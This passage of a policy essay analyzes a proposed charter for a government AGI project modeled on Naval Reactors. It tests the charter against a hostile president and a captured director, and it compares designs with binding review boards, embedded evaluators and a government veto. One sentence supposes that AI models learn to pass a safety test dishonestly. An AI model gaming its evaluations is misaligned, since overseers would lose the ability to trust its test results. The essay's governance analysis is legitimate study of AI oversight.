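> **Section 1.** One person must direct the project's units in the Departments of Energy and Commerce. The director must have led technical work on training or evaluating advanced AI models, and must not have a financial interest in an AI developer or be a serving military officer. Where the departments' safety rules differ, the stricter rule applies. **Section 2.** The Secretaries of Energy and Commerce must appoint the director for six years, with the president's approval. They may end or extend the term only by written agreement, and must send Congress their reasons within seven days. The deputy director acts as director until they appoint a successor. **Section 3.** The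 director is responsible for every model the project builds, from the first plan for its training to the destruction or permanent storage of its weights. This includes security, safety standards, testing, staff training, internal use and release. No large training run, release or grant of new permissions to a model may begin until each affected technical group has agreed in writing or the director has answered its dissent in writing. **Section 4.** The director must have direct access to both secretaries, and every employee and contractor must have direct access to the director. The director must report each serious incident to both secretaries and the responsible committees of Congress within 72 hours.

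The charter deliberately differs from the order in several ways. It excludes serving officers because they have to obey the president as commander in chief. It adds a rule on concurrence and names an acting director. It omits a phrase in section 5 of the order that puts "assigned civilian power reactor programs" under the director, because an equivalent for AI could let a secretary give the director control of private developers without a new law.

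Having the secretaries appoint the director is a compromise. Senate confirmation would be a better check on the candidate, but the president would then make the appointment and could normally dismiss the director, which would make the joint removal rule largely ineffective. A court might still decide that such a powerful director needs Senate confirmation.

### Three tests of the charter

Suppose a new president is convinced that the project's safety rules are holding the country back. The president can't revoke the charter but can choose two secretaries who share this view and have them dismiss the director. Congress receives their reasons a week later, and the deputy takes over.

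The requirement that the next director be qualified would protect the rules less than it does at Naval Reactors. Nearly everyone with experience in naval nuclear propulsion has learned the program's standards, whereas experienced AI researchers disagree sharply about how dangerous the technology is. The president could easily find a qualified researcher who wants to go faster. The president could also leave the project alone and pay a private company to build the next model. The charter would therefore slow a hostile president by some months and make the change conspicuous, but would not prevent it.

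The charter is weakest against a captured director, one who has come to serve a contractor, a political patron or personal ambition. The director answers dissents, sets the safety standards and decides which incidents are serious. The secretaries could remove the director, but they probably know too little to see that anything is wrong. Employees can write directly to the director, but that doesn't help when the director is the problem. Naval Reactors has the same weakness and has relied on choosing good directors.

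Demands to speed up would probably be more common than either of these cases. Suppose the president tells the director that China is three months from AGI and asks to start the next training run on Monday. The director can reply that the law requires written agreement first, and the technical groups can use the delay to record their objections. But a director who wanted to please the president could split the run into smaller ones below the threshold, or answer ten dissents with a sentence each.

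The claim about China might also be wrong. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that false estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. She would therefore have a separate office track rivals, because the people building AGI might exaggerate a threat to justify going faster. That would be a useful addition to the charter, though an intelligence office can also skew its estimates to please a president.

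### A board with binding power

Two other designs deal better with a captured director, because people outside the director's control can stop the work.

| | Charter based on Order 12344 | Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025 | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | A government project | A government project | Private developers |
| Who can stop a training run | The director | The board or the president, and technical staff for a short time | A government agency |
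| If the overseers do nothing | Work continues | Work stops at the next checkpoint | Work generally continues |
| Who looks in from outside | Congress, through incident reports | The board and perhaps a special inspector general | Embedded evaluators and licensed testers |

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a civilian-led board of technical experts whose decisions bind the project. The project would need the board's approval before training a model, after the main phase of training, before staff used the model internally, and before the model gained access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The most consequential decisions would need a supermajority. If the board had five members and needed four votes, any two members could stop the project.

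A captured director could not get past such a board alone, and anyone demanding speed would have to persuade most of its members. A president could probably dismiss them all after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a ruling Hastings-Woodhouse could not have known about in 2025. But an empty board can't approve anything, so a president in a hurry would have to fill the seats. That would take time if the law required Senate confirmation, as it does for the nuclear safety board she takes as a model. A president who wanted to end the project could leave the seats empty.

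Rickover would have objected that a board blurs responsibility, since each member can blame the vote. This is a fair criticism of a board that runs a project, but less so of one that can only approve or reject a director's plan. A bigger problem is that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a model much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that following her rules would delay AGI until the science improves. A government that started the project to beat China might abandon the rules before then.

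### Outside testing and a government veto

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation governing private AI developers: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. These could also apply to a state project, but he calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

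Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes a proposal that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. A much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it could help improve later ones.

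Lifland supports most of this but thinks it falls short. His group estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He wants a longer slowdown, which he believes would require an agreement with China. He also expects disputes over any decision to block a model, because the science of measuring risk is so immature. A state project would face the same disputes for the same reason.

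Embedded evaluators resemble Naval Reactors' resident representatives but would report to someone other than the builder. Naval Reactors has no such evaluators, and Congress could add them to the charter in one sentence. The veto is harder to transfer because a government that owned the project would have to block itself. The agency with the veto should therefore be outside both departments in which the director holds a post.

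Private developers may soon face more outside scrutiny than a state AGI effort modeled on Naval Reactors would. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

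Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before developers could release advanced models. If one of these bills passed but exempted the government's own project, as the Atomic Energy Act exempts naval reactors from licensing, the country's most powerful AI might receive less independent review than any other.

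Liability is another check that would be weaker against the state. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval a passage in which Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with every regulation. People can sue the federal government only where Congress has allowed it, and secrecy would make their case harder to prove.

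The charter could borrow from both designs with one more section:

> Section 5. A board of technical experts, outside both departments, shall review each large training run, release and grant of new permissions. None may proceed without its written approval. Evaluators chosen by the board shall have the same access as the project's staff and may report to Congress without the director's consent.

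This would remove the charter's worst weakness, its vulnerability to a captured director, unless the board were captured too. It would also make it harder to rush a training run or to hide the effects of a hostile president's changes. But it would also slow the project and reduce the director's authority, a significant departure from Rickover's model.

### The danger of a protected office

The main objection to copying these features is that a protected, secret and self-regulating office in charge of AGI might be more dangerous than an unprotected one. Chessen and Martell argue that democracy depends on the "diffusion of power" and that secret, centralized development would concentrate power in a few hands. A naval reactor can only drive a ship, but AGI could write propaganda, break into computers, design weapons and advise on how to win an election.

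The director of Naval Reactors also depends on thousands of people, many of whom would refuse an improper order. A director with AGI might need far fewer, because AI agents could do much of the work. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends planning for an attempted coup by people inside the project, though her design is mainly meant to prevent accidents and misuse.

Legal protection could make bad decisions hard to reverse. If the director adopted a test that models had learned to pass dishonestly, or kept a useful medical model secret for no good reason, a newly elected president might need an act of Congress or two cooperative secretaries to reverse the decision. A commitment as lasting as Rickover's to pressurized-water reactors could do much more harm in AI, because people understand AI less well and it is changing faster.

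Defenders of insulation can reply that the power will exist whether or not the office is protected. A few companies already hold much of it. If a state project replaced them and the president could direct it at will, one person would control AGI with hardly any checks. Under the charter, the president would at least have to deal with two secretaries, a director, a board and Congress. Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose, because a foreign government that stole the weights would have the same power with none of these limits.

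Self-regulation is also possible outside a state project. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. INPO's example suggests that such a body can do real good, but mostly when a government regulator backs it.

The objection seems decisive against copying Naval Reactors exactly. One office should not design an AGI, write its safety rules, judge the office's own compliance and decide what the public may know. The objection is weaker against a law that protects outside reviewers and the duty to report, because those protections limit the director's power. Congress could also keep the people who build AGI from deciding what to use it for, much as the Navy keeps the director of Naval Reactors out of the command of ships.

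The remaining problem, secrecy, has only a partial remedy. Members of Congress, judges and evaluators with security clearances could see what the project was doing, but they could not tell voters much about it. A board whose members all had clearances and had worked with the project for years might also come to share the director's views.
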